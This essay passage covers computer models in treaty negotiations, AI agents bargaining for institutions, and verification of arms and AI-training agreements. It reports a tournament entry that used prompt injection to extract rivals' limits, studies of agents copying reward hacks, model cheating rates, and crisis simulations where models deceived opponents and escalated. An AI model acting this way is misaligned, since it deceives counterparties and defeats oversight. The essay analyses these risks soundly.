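Suspicious delegates had good reason to ignore the model. It came from a country with a large stake in the result, and its builders had government funding, at least later on. *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1982) acknowledges funding for the project from the US Commerce Department and the State Department's Law of the Sea Office.

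The model's most helpful feature was probably that delegates could inspect and change its assumptions. The MIT team printed the starting value of every main variable, and a user who thought the nickel price was too high could change it and run the program again. The team had also worked out more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the four big mining consortia, although the consortia reviewed drafts. This made it harder for the companies to plead poverty, because a public estimate had partly replaced their private information.

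Sebenius adds an odder reason in his 1984 book, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*. The MIT team had plainly not designed the model for these talks. It had American taxes built in and hardly dealt with the treaty's financial terms, so it didn't look built to win the argument. Quaker and Methodist groups also arranged seminars where delegates could question the team in person.

The model also gave delegates a respectable way to change their minds. In Sebenius's terms, a negotiator can be "convinced" by figures without having "conceded" anything to an opponent. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the finance group, reported that the group could not have continued without an agreed set of assumptions.

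### Acid rain and unequal targets

Europe's first sulphur protocol, in 1985, committed every country that joined to cutting its emissions by 30%. Governments agreed to this without any integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. An equal percentage cut is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands.

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur, and each can remove it for $500 a tonne. The wind carries 20% of A's sulphur and 10% of B's to a sensitive forest, so the forest gets 30,000 tonnes. If both countries cut emissions by 30%, the forest gets 9,000 tonnes less, and they spend $30 million between them. A could achieve the same result alone by cutting 45%, for $22.5 million. This plan is cheaper overall, but A pays $22.5 million instead of $15 million, while B pays nothing.

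RAINS, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, did this calculation for the whole of Europe. The model used each country's expected energy use to calculate its sulphur emissions and the cost of reducing them. Tables of weather data then gave the share of each country's sulphur that would fall on each square of a map. RAINS compared the total for each square with that square's critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term.

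Negotiators could test their own plans this way, or they could ask for the cheapest plan that met a chosen target. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* calls the second use "optimization mode". In symbols, the program looked for the national emissions *E*<sub>i</sub> that would

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> *C*<sub>i</sub>(*E*<sub>i</sub>), subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> ≤ *D*<sub>j</sub> for every square *j*.

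Here *C*<sub>i</sub> is what country *i* pays to hold its emissions at *E*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of its sulphur that lands on square *j*, *b*<sub>j</sub> is background sulphur, and *D*<sub>j</sub> is the most sulphur the negotiators will allow there.

The program couldn't determine *D*<sub>j</sub>. Deposition couldn't be cut to the critical load everywhere, so negotiators worked from a scenario that closed 60% of the gap between existing deposition and the critical loads. The choice of 60% was a political judgement about how much damage to accept and how much to spend.

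IIASA had a better claim to neutrality than MIT. In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa recalls that twelve countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1972 as a bridge between East and West. It tried not to help one country against another, and kept "a comfortable distance" from the people making decisions. In 1989 the environment ministers of the Netherlands and Poland, one from each side of the Iron Curtain, signed the opening text of IIASA's *The RAINS Model of Acidification*. Governments supplied and checked much of the model's data on their own countries, and the model ran on an ordinary personal computer. Other research groups had built similar models, whose results also favored unequal cuts.

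The governments used the RAINS results as a starting point for bargaining, and accepted unequal targets in the Oslo protocol of 1994. Under the 60% scenario, Britain would have cut its emissions by nearly 80% by 2000. Britain, which still burned a lot of coal, agreed instead to cuts of 50% by 2000, 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010, all measured from 1980. Germany promised 83% by 2000 and Spain 35%.

### Would delegates trust a language model in the same way?

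A large language model would start at a disadvantage, because its knowledge is stored in billions of unlabelled numbers. If asked for its assumptions, it will list some, but nobody can be sure that those assumptions produced the answer. A slightly different question may also produce a different answer.

The Seabed Authority's more recent dealings with MIT show why a readable list of assumptions matters. The Authority commissioned a new model of mining payments, and in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (2024), the marine scientist Andrew Thaler describes noticing some puzzling manganese prices in it. Two other critics objected that the analysis left out damage to ecosystems, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Economic Model of the System of Payments and Stakeholder Feedback* (2020). That omission is serious for outsiders who bear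 the damage, but the critics could find it, whereas with a language model they might not have known where to look.

Governments could run a language model themselves if its developer published the trained model. The developer could not then alter their copy during the talks, but could already have slanted the model in training. A neutral institute could run it instead, but would probably have to get the model from a company in one of the negotiating countries.

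Having a language model help write an ordinary simulation seems more promising. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, wanted negotiators to build their models together, but recognised that people with the authority to negotiate rarely have time to master complex modelling. An AI could write the code, explain it to each delegate and rerun it after every objection. The figures would come from equations that each side's experts had checked, so nobody would have to trust the AI to get them right.

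But making models easier to build also makes it easier for each side to bring its own. Nyhart and Samarasan quote the phrase "the battle of the print-out" for this situation, in which people use computers to confuse or bully each other. Few delegations in 1978 could have built a rival to the MIT model, but with AI every delegation could build one in an afternoon. It would then be hard to find a model built before anyone had a reason to slant it.

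### The second negotiation, at home

On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. India Environment Portal's *The devil and the deep sea* lists the four opponents as the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. The United States had bargained over the financial terms for years before voting against the treaty.

Most of their objections had little to do with fees. Ratiner and Wright, whose law firm had clients considering seabed mining, had set out the industry's case four years earlier. They complained that the Authority would have enormous discretion, that it would run a mining company in competition with the industry, and that a review conference could change the whole system after twenty years or so. A company might spend a billion dollars on a mine and then find that diplomats had changed the rules. A financial model can do little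 about this commitment problem. Doelling's figures include a two-year delay after the money is spent, which cuts the return from 18% to 13%, but they don't show how likely the Authority is to cause one.

Control of the Authority also mattered. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) estimated what 149 states wanted from its voting rules and used the results to explain why the main industrial countries did not support the 1982 text.

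The Convention limited how much metal companies could take from the seabed. The calculations favoured the treaty on this issue, but they made no difference. Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, argued that the limit would have "no bite", because experts, including American ones, expected enough sites for everyone who wanted to mine. He thought the American objection to it was mainly ideological. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where basic values clash.

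The political scientist Robert Putnam offered a general account of such failures in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He describes diplomacy as a game on two levels. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each has to win approval at home from a legislature, a cabinet or powerful interest groups. Putnam calls the deals that would win this approval a negotiator's win-set. A treaty is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

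In the earlier 100-point contest, both governments preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70 to fighting. Suppose B's parliament will reject any deal that leaves B with less than 45. A can then get at most 55, so only splits that give A between 50 and 55 remain possible. If A's legislature also insists on at least 60 for A, no deal can pass in both countries, even though the two governments could agree on one.

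A difficult parliament can also help its own negotiators. If A believes that B's parliament won't compromise, A has to settle for 55 when it might have got 70. Every negotiator therefore has a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, which creates another kind of private information. Putnam distinguishes this from involuntary defection, in which negotiators sincerely promise something but can't get it ratified.

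This account helps explain why Britain got an extra ten years in the Oslo protocol. The extension made the plan worse by the model's standard, but easier for a government with coal-fired power stations to accept.

The United States is an especially hard case because a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. The Law of the Sea Convention didn't get as far as a Senate vote. The finance deal had been struck under Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election to Ronald Reagan. In March 1981 the new administration announced that it wouldn't conclude the treaty that session, and within days it replaced the head of the US delegation.

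AI might help countries settle their internal disagreements over a treaty. Raiffa blames many failed talks on badly prepared instructions, where each faction at home adds its demands and the negotiator is left with an extreme position. He suggests that the winners from a deal compensate the losers in their own country, as rich countries compensated poor ones under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An AI mediator could interview ministries and legislators before the delegation leaves and look for packages that enough of them would support, although it couldn't bind whoever wins the next election.

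A further agreement in 1994 gave the industrial countries most of what they wanted. It rewrote the seabed rules and cancelled nearly all the financial terms that delegates had worked out with the MIT model. The United States signed that agreement but still hasn't joined the Convention. *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* (Groves, 2012) gives the opponents' view that American companies would do better under domestic law. Greenpeace (2026) reported that the Authority had not approved any contracts for commercial mining as of February 2026.

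## AI delegates that bargain for one side

Delegates at the law of the sea conference carried instructions from their governments and had to bring home a text those governments would accept. An AI delegate has much the same job. Unlike an AI mediator, it has no duty to the other side. If institution A's delegate learns that institution B would settle for less, it should use that to bargain for A, whereas a mediator should keep it to itself.

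Companies have begun to use such systems. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Walmart adopted one in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too numerous for its staff to handle individually.

### From instructions to a deal

A delegate first has to find out what its principal, the party it acts for, wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which copies of the company's AI model, Claude, bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes, and the answers became the instructions for that employee's agent. It asked what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. One employee wanted the agent to open with very low bids, and another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice.

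An agent can't learn everything its owner wants in ten minutes, and one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, say such mistakes can happen because people can't state everything they want or because the agent misreads what they do state. They expect delegates to do better when preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about schools, commuting, light, noise and much else. An institution's preferences are more like the buyer's, and its departments may disagree about them.

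A delegate that misreads its principal can leave both sides worse off. When the two labs traded inspection against waiting time, A got 70 points and B got 80. If A's delegate gets A's priorities backwards, both delegates will fight over the waiting time, and they may well settle halfway on both issues, with 50 points each.

Even an accurate ranking can mislead if it leaves out the reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of preference models in general, which record that someone prefers one thing to another but cannot represent why. Lab A objected to inspectors because a training method might leak. A delegate given this reason can accept inspectors who see only test records, while one told only "no inspectors" will turn them away.

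Next, the delegate plans its negotiation. In the 100-point dispute, A's delegate would note that A should refuse anything below 50, estimate that B's limit is around 70, and choose an opening demand. The two sides then exchange offers until they agree or one walks away. Software has an advantage because it doesn't get tired and can hold many conversations at once. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

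Finally, somebody has to approve the result. Anthropic's agents closed their deals without checking back, though the company says people should not use agents this way in the real world. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the Shahidi paper, the economist David Rothschild argues that a misunderstanding matters far more when an agent can commit its principal to a deal than when it only assists. A government could let its delegate settle small points alone and bring back anything that touches security. But these reviews limit how much time AI can save. If a ministry needs two weeks to review each draft, ten drafts take twenty weeks, however fast the delegate writes them.

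### An envoy's assistant

The Ukraine peace talks offer a public example of AI assisting one side while people make the decisions. Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev told an AI conference in Moscow, run by the Russian bank Sberbank, that he has asked AI how a deal could better reflect Russia's position. 24 Канал reported that he uses AI to analyse draft peace agreements. *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна (2026), reports that he also wants the text to argue for Russia's concerns more persuasively. He didn't name the models he uses.

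Dmitriev's question is how to move the terms towards Russia. In the 100-point dispute, this is like A asking how to get 68 instead of 60, which creates nothing new for the two sides to share. A mediator would have to ask which terms both sides could accept. Dmitriev's method might still help both sides by accident, because when a government explains a concern clearly, the other side can more easily find a way to meet it without giving up much. But it could also make a deal harder to reach. The AI mediator that Bergen and Kraus tested flattered the students it interviewed, and an adviser that tells each government its case is strong could leave both expecting more than any deal could give them.

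Ukraine can ask its own systems the same kind of question. If both sides get equally good help, the terms may hardly change, though both will come with better arguments.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Some economists and technologists expect AI delegates to do much more than write better briefing papers. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, presents the most ambitious version of this view in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from externalities, the costs that one person's activity imposes on others, such as smoke from a factory. Governments usually respond with bans and taxes, which treat everyone alike because officials can't know how much each person minds. Krier prefers Coase's alternative, private bargaining, and thinks transaction costs are the main reason it rarely happens.

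Each person could have an AI advocate that knows their circumstances. In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery company wants to use. The family's agent quotes a high price for letting a diesel truck through, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

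Krier guesses that AI delegates might do for pennies the work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today. If so, two labs could make an agreement worth $6,000 to them, which would now cost more to negotiate than they would gain. Institutions could also write far more detailed agreements. For example, a hundred labs might each have a rule suited to what they build, instead of one rule for all new models.

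Shahidi and colleagues, a group of economists, are more cautious and put a question mark after "Coasean Singularity" in their title. They agree that agents might do most of the work that creates transaction costs at very little expense. They also suggest that delegates could ask sensitive questions without revealing private information. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question reveals something about her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every permitted question, asking about leave reveals nothing. A government in arms talks has a similar problem when it asks how inspectors would treat one particular site, and its delegate could avoid the problem by asking about every site on the list.

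### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Private bargaining depends on who holds which rights at the start. Before neighbours can trade over noise, for example, someone has to decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that AI agents can't decide this and would rely on existing law and democratic politics. Who pays depends on this choice. If AI labs have a right to race, the public has to pay them to slow down, whereas the labs have to pay the public if it has a right not to bear the risk. No court or treaty has settled which of these rights applies across countries. Krier adds that the poor may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money, so even smooth bargaining can produce a result that mainly reflects wealth.

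People can also hold out for a higher payment. To address this, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they'd accept for letting a developer build, and software uses these figures to make one offer at the same price for everyone. He thinks owners will be honest, since overstating their figure could make the deal fail and wouldn't raise their own payment.

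A worthwhile deal can fail when everyone has a veto. Suppose a developer needs 100 owners to agree to a building, and the minimum payments they would truly accept are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. The building harms them by about $500,000 in total, so a developer who gains $700,000 from it could compensate them all and still profit. But if all the owners are paid the same price, it has to satisfy the most reluctant one, who wants nearly $10,000. The total would be almost $1 million, so the developer gives up. Paying each owner only their own minimum would cost about $500,000, but then they would all have reason to exaggerate it. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, when everybody has private information and a veto, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows.

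Krier also suggests that owners who keep naming absurd prices could lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. Either remedy might work in a town whose council can impose it, but no comparable body can impose it on a treaty's hundred possible members, and a state that dislikes the fee can stay out.

Enforcement is an even bigger gap. If the delivery company agrees to pay the family and then doesn't, Krier expects a court to make it pay. He also recognises what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem: a ruler can't credibly promise not to misuse power later, because nobody can force the ruler to keep the promise. Krier hopes that public records of every deal, along with automated auditing, would discourage rulers from cheating. That might work within a country that has voters and judges. But the commitment problem is clearest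 between two governments, and even effortless negotiation wouldn't make a surprise attack less tempting. Krier suggests only that agents might one day help with disputes between states, after they have proved reliable on smaller matters such as thermostats and parking.

Parties that bargain through AI delegates still have reasons to hide information. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold facts to get a better price, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to software as much as to people. Firms may respond to capable buying agents by making their prices harder to compare. Rothschild notes that the big online platforms could restrict communication between outside agents to keep customers from leaving, which would preserve some of the transaction costs that delegates are expected to eliminate.

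Making offers easy to produce also causes problems. When job applicants can send a tailored letter to every employer, employers are overwhelmed and find it harder to choose. The same could happen in diplomacy. A foreign minister who spends a week on a proposal shows that the government takes it seriously. An AI delegate can open a thousand conversations in an afternoon, so its proposals don't carry that signal, and the ministries that receive them have to work out which ones are serious.

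### Whether delegates strike more deals

The largest experiment so far is a tournament that Vaccaro and colleagues ran from MIT. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to each write instructions for a negotiating agent, then paired every agent with every other. This produced about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions.

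Friendly agents reached more deals, but once a deal was certain, they got less out of it than cold agents did, and pushy agents got more. The entry with the best overall record had its agent prepare at length before it spoke, working out its priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors. In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury gave human negotiators similar advice about preparation and good manners.

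Another entry got the most value for itself by cheating. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made rival AI agents reveal what they would accept. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the tournament. Its designer worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

An institution should worry that its AI delegate could leak its secrets, because the delegate carries them into a conversation with an opponent. If B's delegate reveals that B would let A have 70 points, A will ask for 70. B could protect itself by withholding its real limit and telling the delegate only to check before letting A have more than 60, but checking more often would make the delegate slower.

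In Anthropic's trial, which used real goods, each employee's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents traded for a week in December 2025 on the company's messaging system. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. On average people rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Many of the items had probably been sitting in closets because selling them wasn't worth the effort, which fits the transaction-cost argument.

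Neither experiment shows that delegates strike more deals than people would, because the tournament had no group of humans negotiating with each other and Anthropic didn't run a market without AI. Anthropic's volunteers were also colleagues with little reason to cheat, and they handed over their goods in person at a party, whereas two rival labs would find it harder to carry out a deal than to negotiate one.

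*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tests whether agents choose well among many options in a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. Agents for invented customers search for businesses, question them and place orders, while other agents answer for the businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool worked perfectly. They did much worse as the number of options grew, and every model tended to take the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025 and may have lost this tendency. If they haven't, a delegate that can approach fifty potential partners will still tend to accept the first proposal it gets, even if a later one is better.

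### When one side has the stronger model

Anthropic also ran an experiment without telling its volunteers. It held the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Among items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. If the two effects add up, moving the stronger model from the buyer's side to the seller's raises the price by about $5, compared with an average sale price of $20. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

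The people who lost out mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the results without saying which was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

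Asking for tough bargaining made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT tournament, but its entrants had practised against other agents and revised what they wrote, while Anthropic's volunteers had only chatted for a few minutes. People probably gain from giving their agents careful instructions, but not from a vague request to be aggressive.

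*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that different models got significantly different results for their users in simulated sales, and that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. The evidence is still thin, but it suggests that a stronger model gains an advantage.

A government may not notice when its AI delegate gets it a worse deal than it could have had. It has experts, which Anthropic's volunteers didn't, and it can have a second AI system review a draft before anyone signs. But someone who sold a bicycle too cheaply can look up what other bicycles cost, while a treaty on AI training runs has no market price. A government that got 52 points out of a possible 70 may never learn that it could have had 65. If one side can always afford the better model, the other side's small losses will add up over hundreds of agreements, with political effects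 well beyond the bargaining.

### Whether AI systems cooperate with one another

If institutions let software handle their everyday dealings, cooperation between them will depend partly on how the software behaves. Researchers have tested that behavior with the games economists use to study people.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five AI agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 and they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

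Most of the models emptied the lake. Across this game and two similar ones, even the best model sustained the shared resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other. The agents did better when the researchers told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to. Much of the failure seems to have come from poor foresight, and 2026 models can certainly do the arithmetic involved.

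But better reasoning may not make AI delegates more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) had models play a game in which each could pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, or keep its money and still benefit from what the others paid in. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than some older models that don't. This fits the two games described at the start. A player who thinks harder may see that cooperating is in its interest in a stag hunt, but will see that cheating is in its interest in a prisoner's dilemma.

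Agents also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it) with about 20,000 agents built on six of the leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat hardly reduced the cheating, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

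Human cooperation often relies on the opposite tendency. People who see a cheat caught usually become more careful, which is why punishing cheats in public is worthwhile. If delegates copy the cheating despite seeing it punished, one dishonest delegate could lead a whole group to cheat. Vaid's agents worked on tasks as teammates, though, and did not represent rival institutions. Rivals' delegates would have less reason to trust each other's example, and probably more reason to cheat.

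Models also differ a lot in how honest they are to begin with. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that, across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An institution might reasonably ask which model the other side is using before it lets the two delegates talk. If a delegate has fifty independent opportunities to cheat and is as likely to cheat at each one as it was in the tests, even a rate of 0.8% gives it about a 33% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is about 88%.

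The most alarming results come from simulated crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each round, the models could announce one action and take another, and they often did this to deceive their opponents. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats were more likely to make the opponent escalate than comply.

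Deadlines also affected GPT-5.2, which was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. Repeated dealings discourage cheating only while the parties expect to deal with each other again, so a delegate that behaves well early in a negotiation may not do so just before the deadline.

The 95% should not be read as a forecast. No lives are at stake in a simulation, and the models were trained on many thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, so they may be producing the kind of scene the prompt suggests. A real leader also has to deal with generals, lawyers and voters, and usually wants to survive. Payne himself argues that researchers should check such simulations against what they know of human reasoning. The games are more useful for comparisons, because a researcher can run the same crisis twenty times and change only the deadline, or let the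 fishing agents talk in only some of the runs, which no one can do with real governments. They can also show that a failure is possible. A foreign ministry that sees a model bluff and escalate in a game has good reason to have a person read the model's messages before they are sent in a crisis.

A ministry can test only its own delegate this way, and the other side's may behave differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations run their own under agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. They warn that once agents deal across organisations, problems can arise that no single organisation can control. Delegates from rival states would start in something like the third setting. To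 reach the second, their governments would have to agree on when a delegate's commitments are binding, what records each side keeps, and whether prompt injection counts as bad faith. Those rules would probably have to be negotiated by people rather than by the delegates.

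## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Once rivals have agreed on rules, each needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping them. They could let inspectors in, but inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating usually also see information unrelated to compliance. Amodei's offer to have outside evaluators work inside Anthropic has this problem. Rival labs would be most reassured by evaluators they had picked themselves, but Anthropic would be especially reluctant to let those evaluators read its training code.

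Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by opening its territory to the other side, but in their view it refuses because the same openness would help an enemy in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, doesn't account for this refusal.

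Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so anyone who confirmed that the programmes were over would also learn how to get past his guards. Saddam feared that inspections could get him killed, and the fear was reasonable, because the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials were right to be suspicious, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but they took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

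### How likely detection has to be

Inspections don't have to catch every violation. Suppose a party gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses *L* if the other side catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Keeping the promise pays at least as well when

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 50 and *L* = 100, the chance of detection has to be at least 50/150, or one third. A fairly light inspection might achieve that. But if a secret training run would give a lab a lead worth 400, and that lead would reduce the loss its rivals could impose to 25, the required chance rises to 94%. Detection also has to come early enough for the rivals to respond.

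Inspectors can also accuse the innocent. Suppose they check 1,000 sites, of which 50 are cheating. They correctly flag 45 of the cheats (90%) and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 honest sites (5%). About half of the alarms are then false, even though the inspectors judge about 95% of sites correctly. If only 1% of sites cheat, the same error rates make about 85% of alarms false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of cheating when compliance is high.

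A government that knows this will hesitate to punish anyone, which weakens deterrence. If it punishes on every alarm instead, it will sometimes punish honest parties, and they will have less reason to stay honest. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the one third in the first example rises to about 37%.

A second, independent check of every flagged site would clear all but two or three of the honest ones and confirm 40 or 41 of the cheats. But inspectors would have to inspect more than 90 sites more closely, half of them innocent, and would see more secrets. This problem doesn't arise in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspections can miss a violation but never produce a false alarm. That is a bigger simplification for AI than for missiles, since a banned training run and a permitted one can use the same chips.

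### How much an inspection can reveal

In the 100-point dispute, A wins a fight with probability 0.6, and B would rather fight than let A have more than 70. Suppose they agree to give A 60, and A's inspectors visit B's bases. If what they learn raises A's chance of winning to 0.65, a fight is worth 55 to A, and the agreement survives. If it raises A's chance to 0.85, a fight is worth 75, and A will want at least that much. B expects this, so it refuses the inspections, and without them A won't trust B to comply.

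An agreement therefore needs inspections that deter cheating without revealing too much, and sometimes no inspection can do both. Coe and Vaynman find that this depends largely on the weapon. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so the great powers of the 1920s could limit them and rely on spies and newspapers to report any extra ones. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors on the ground. Britain opposed such inspections, partly to hide from everyone, including its ally France, how low its stocks of war material had run.

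AI resembles both cases. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but one that is training a new model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. Inspecting the inside could expose trade secrets.

### What worked for nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964, but agreed to a similar one in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos from orbit without permission, so neither had to reveal anything new.

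Satellites couldn't monitor the shorter-range missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished, because their launchers could be moved at night. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have turned up at factories working on stealth aircraft.

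In the second round, the Americans asked for less and got further. They proposed permanent monitoring at only one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew this would miss some violations. Soviet attitudes had also changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the leadership decided that the armed forces objected to inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can itself make arms control possible, so better sensors may explain only part of the progress.

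Warheads are harder to check than missiles. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the readings would reveal how the warhead is built. Physicists have addressed this with an information barrier, electronics that analyse the readings and show the inspector only a green or red light. The light might turn green if the container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium, or if the readings match those of a warhead both sides accept as genuine.

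The warhead's owner fears that the information barrier, the box that checks the warhead, will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes and let the inspector choose five at random to take home and pull apart. If the owner rigged one box, the inspector has an even chance of finding it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes. No treaty has yet used one to check warheads.

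The INF Treaty collapsed despite good monitoring. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, detection worked, but Russia had too little to lose from getting caught to be deterred. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia also suspended its participation in the transparency process of another treaty, New START, a year after invading Ukraine.

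### An AI auditor, step by step

An AI auditor would be an information barrier that could check more than a radiation detector can. A detector tests for one thing in one kind of object, while a language model could read a lab's training logs, invoices and emails to answer any question the parties had agreed on. Suppose labs A and B have promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and B wants to check whether A has complied.

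The parties have to agree on a final list of questions before the audit begins, because follow-up questions can reveal too much. Answering no to "Did A exceed the limit between March and June?" gives little away. But if B could keep asking whether A's largest run was above or below some figure, 20 yes-or-no answers would pin down its size to about one part in a million.

The auditor then runs on a sealed computer with no outside connection. A loads its records, and the auditor requests any that seem to be missing, such as the logs of a cluster that appears only in the electricity bills. Nobody from B sees the records or the requests.

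Next, the auditor sends both labs the same short report, in a format the labs agreed on beforehand. In it, the auditor answers each question, rates how complete the data was, and says whether A tried to mislead it. B needs the last two because "no violation found" means little if A handed over only half its logs. The fixed format protects A, since an auditor writing freely could reveal a secret through its wording, even by accident.

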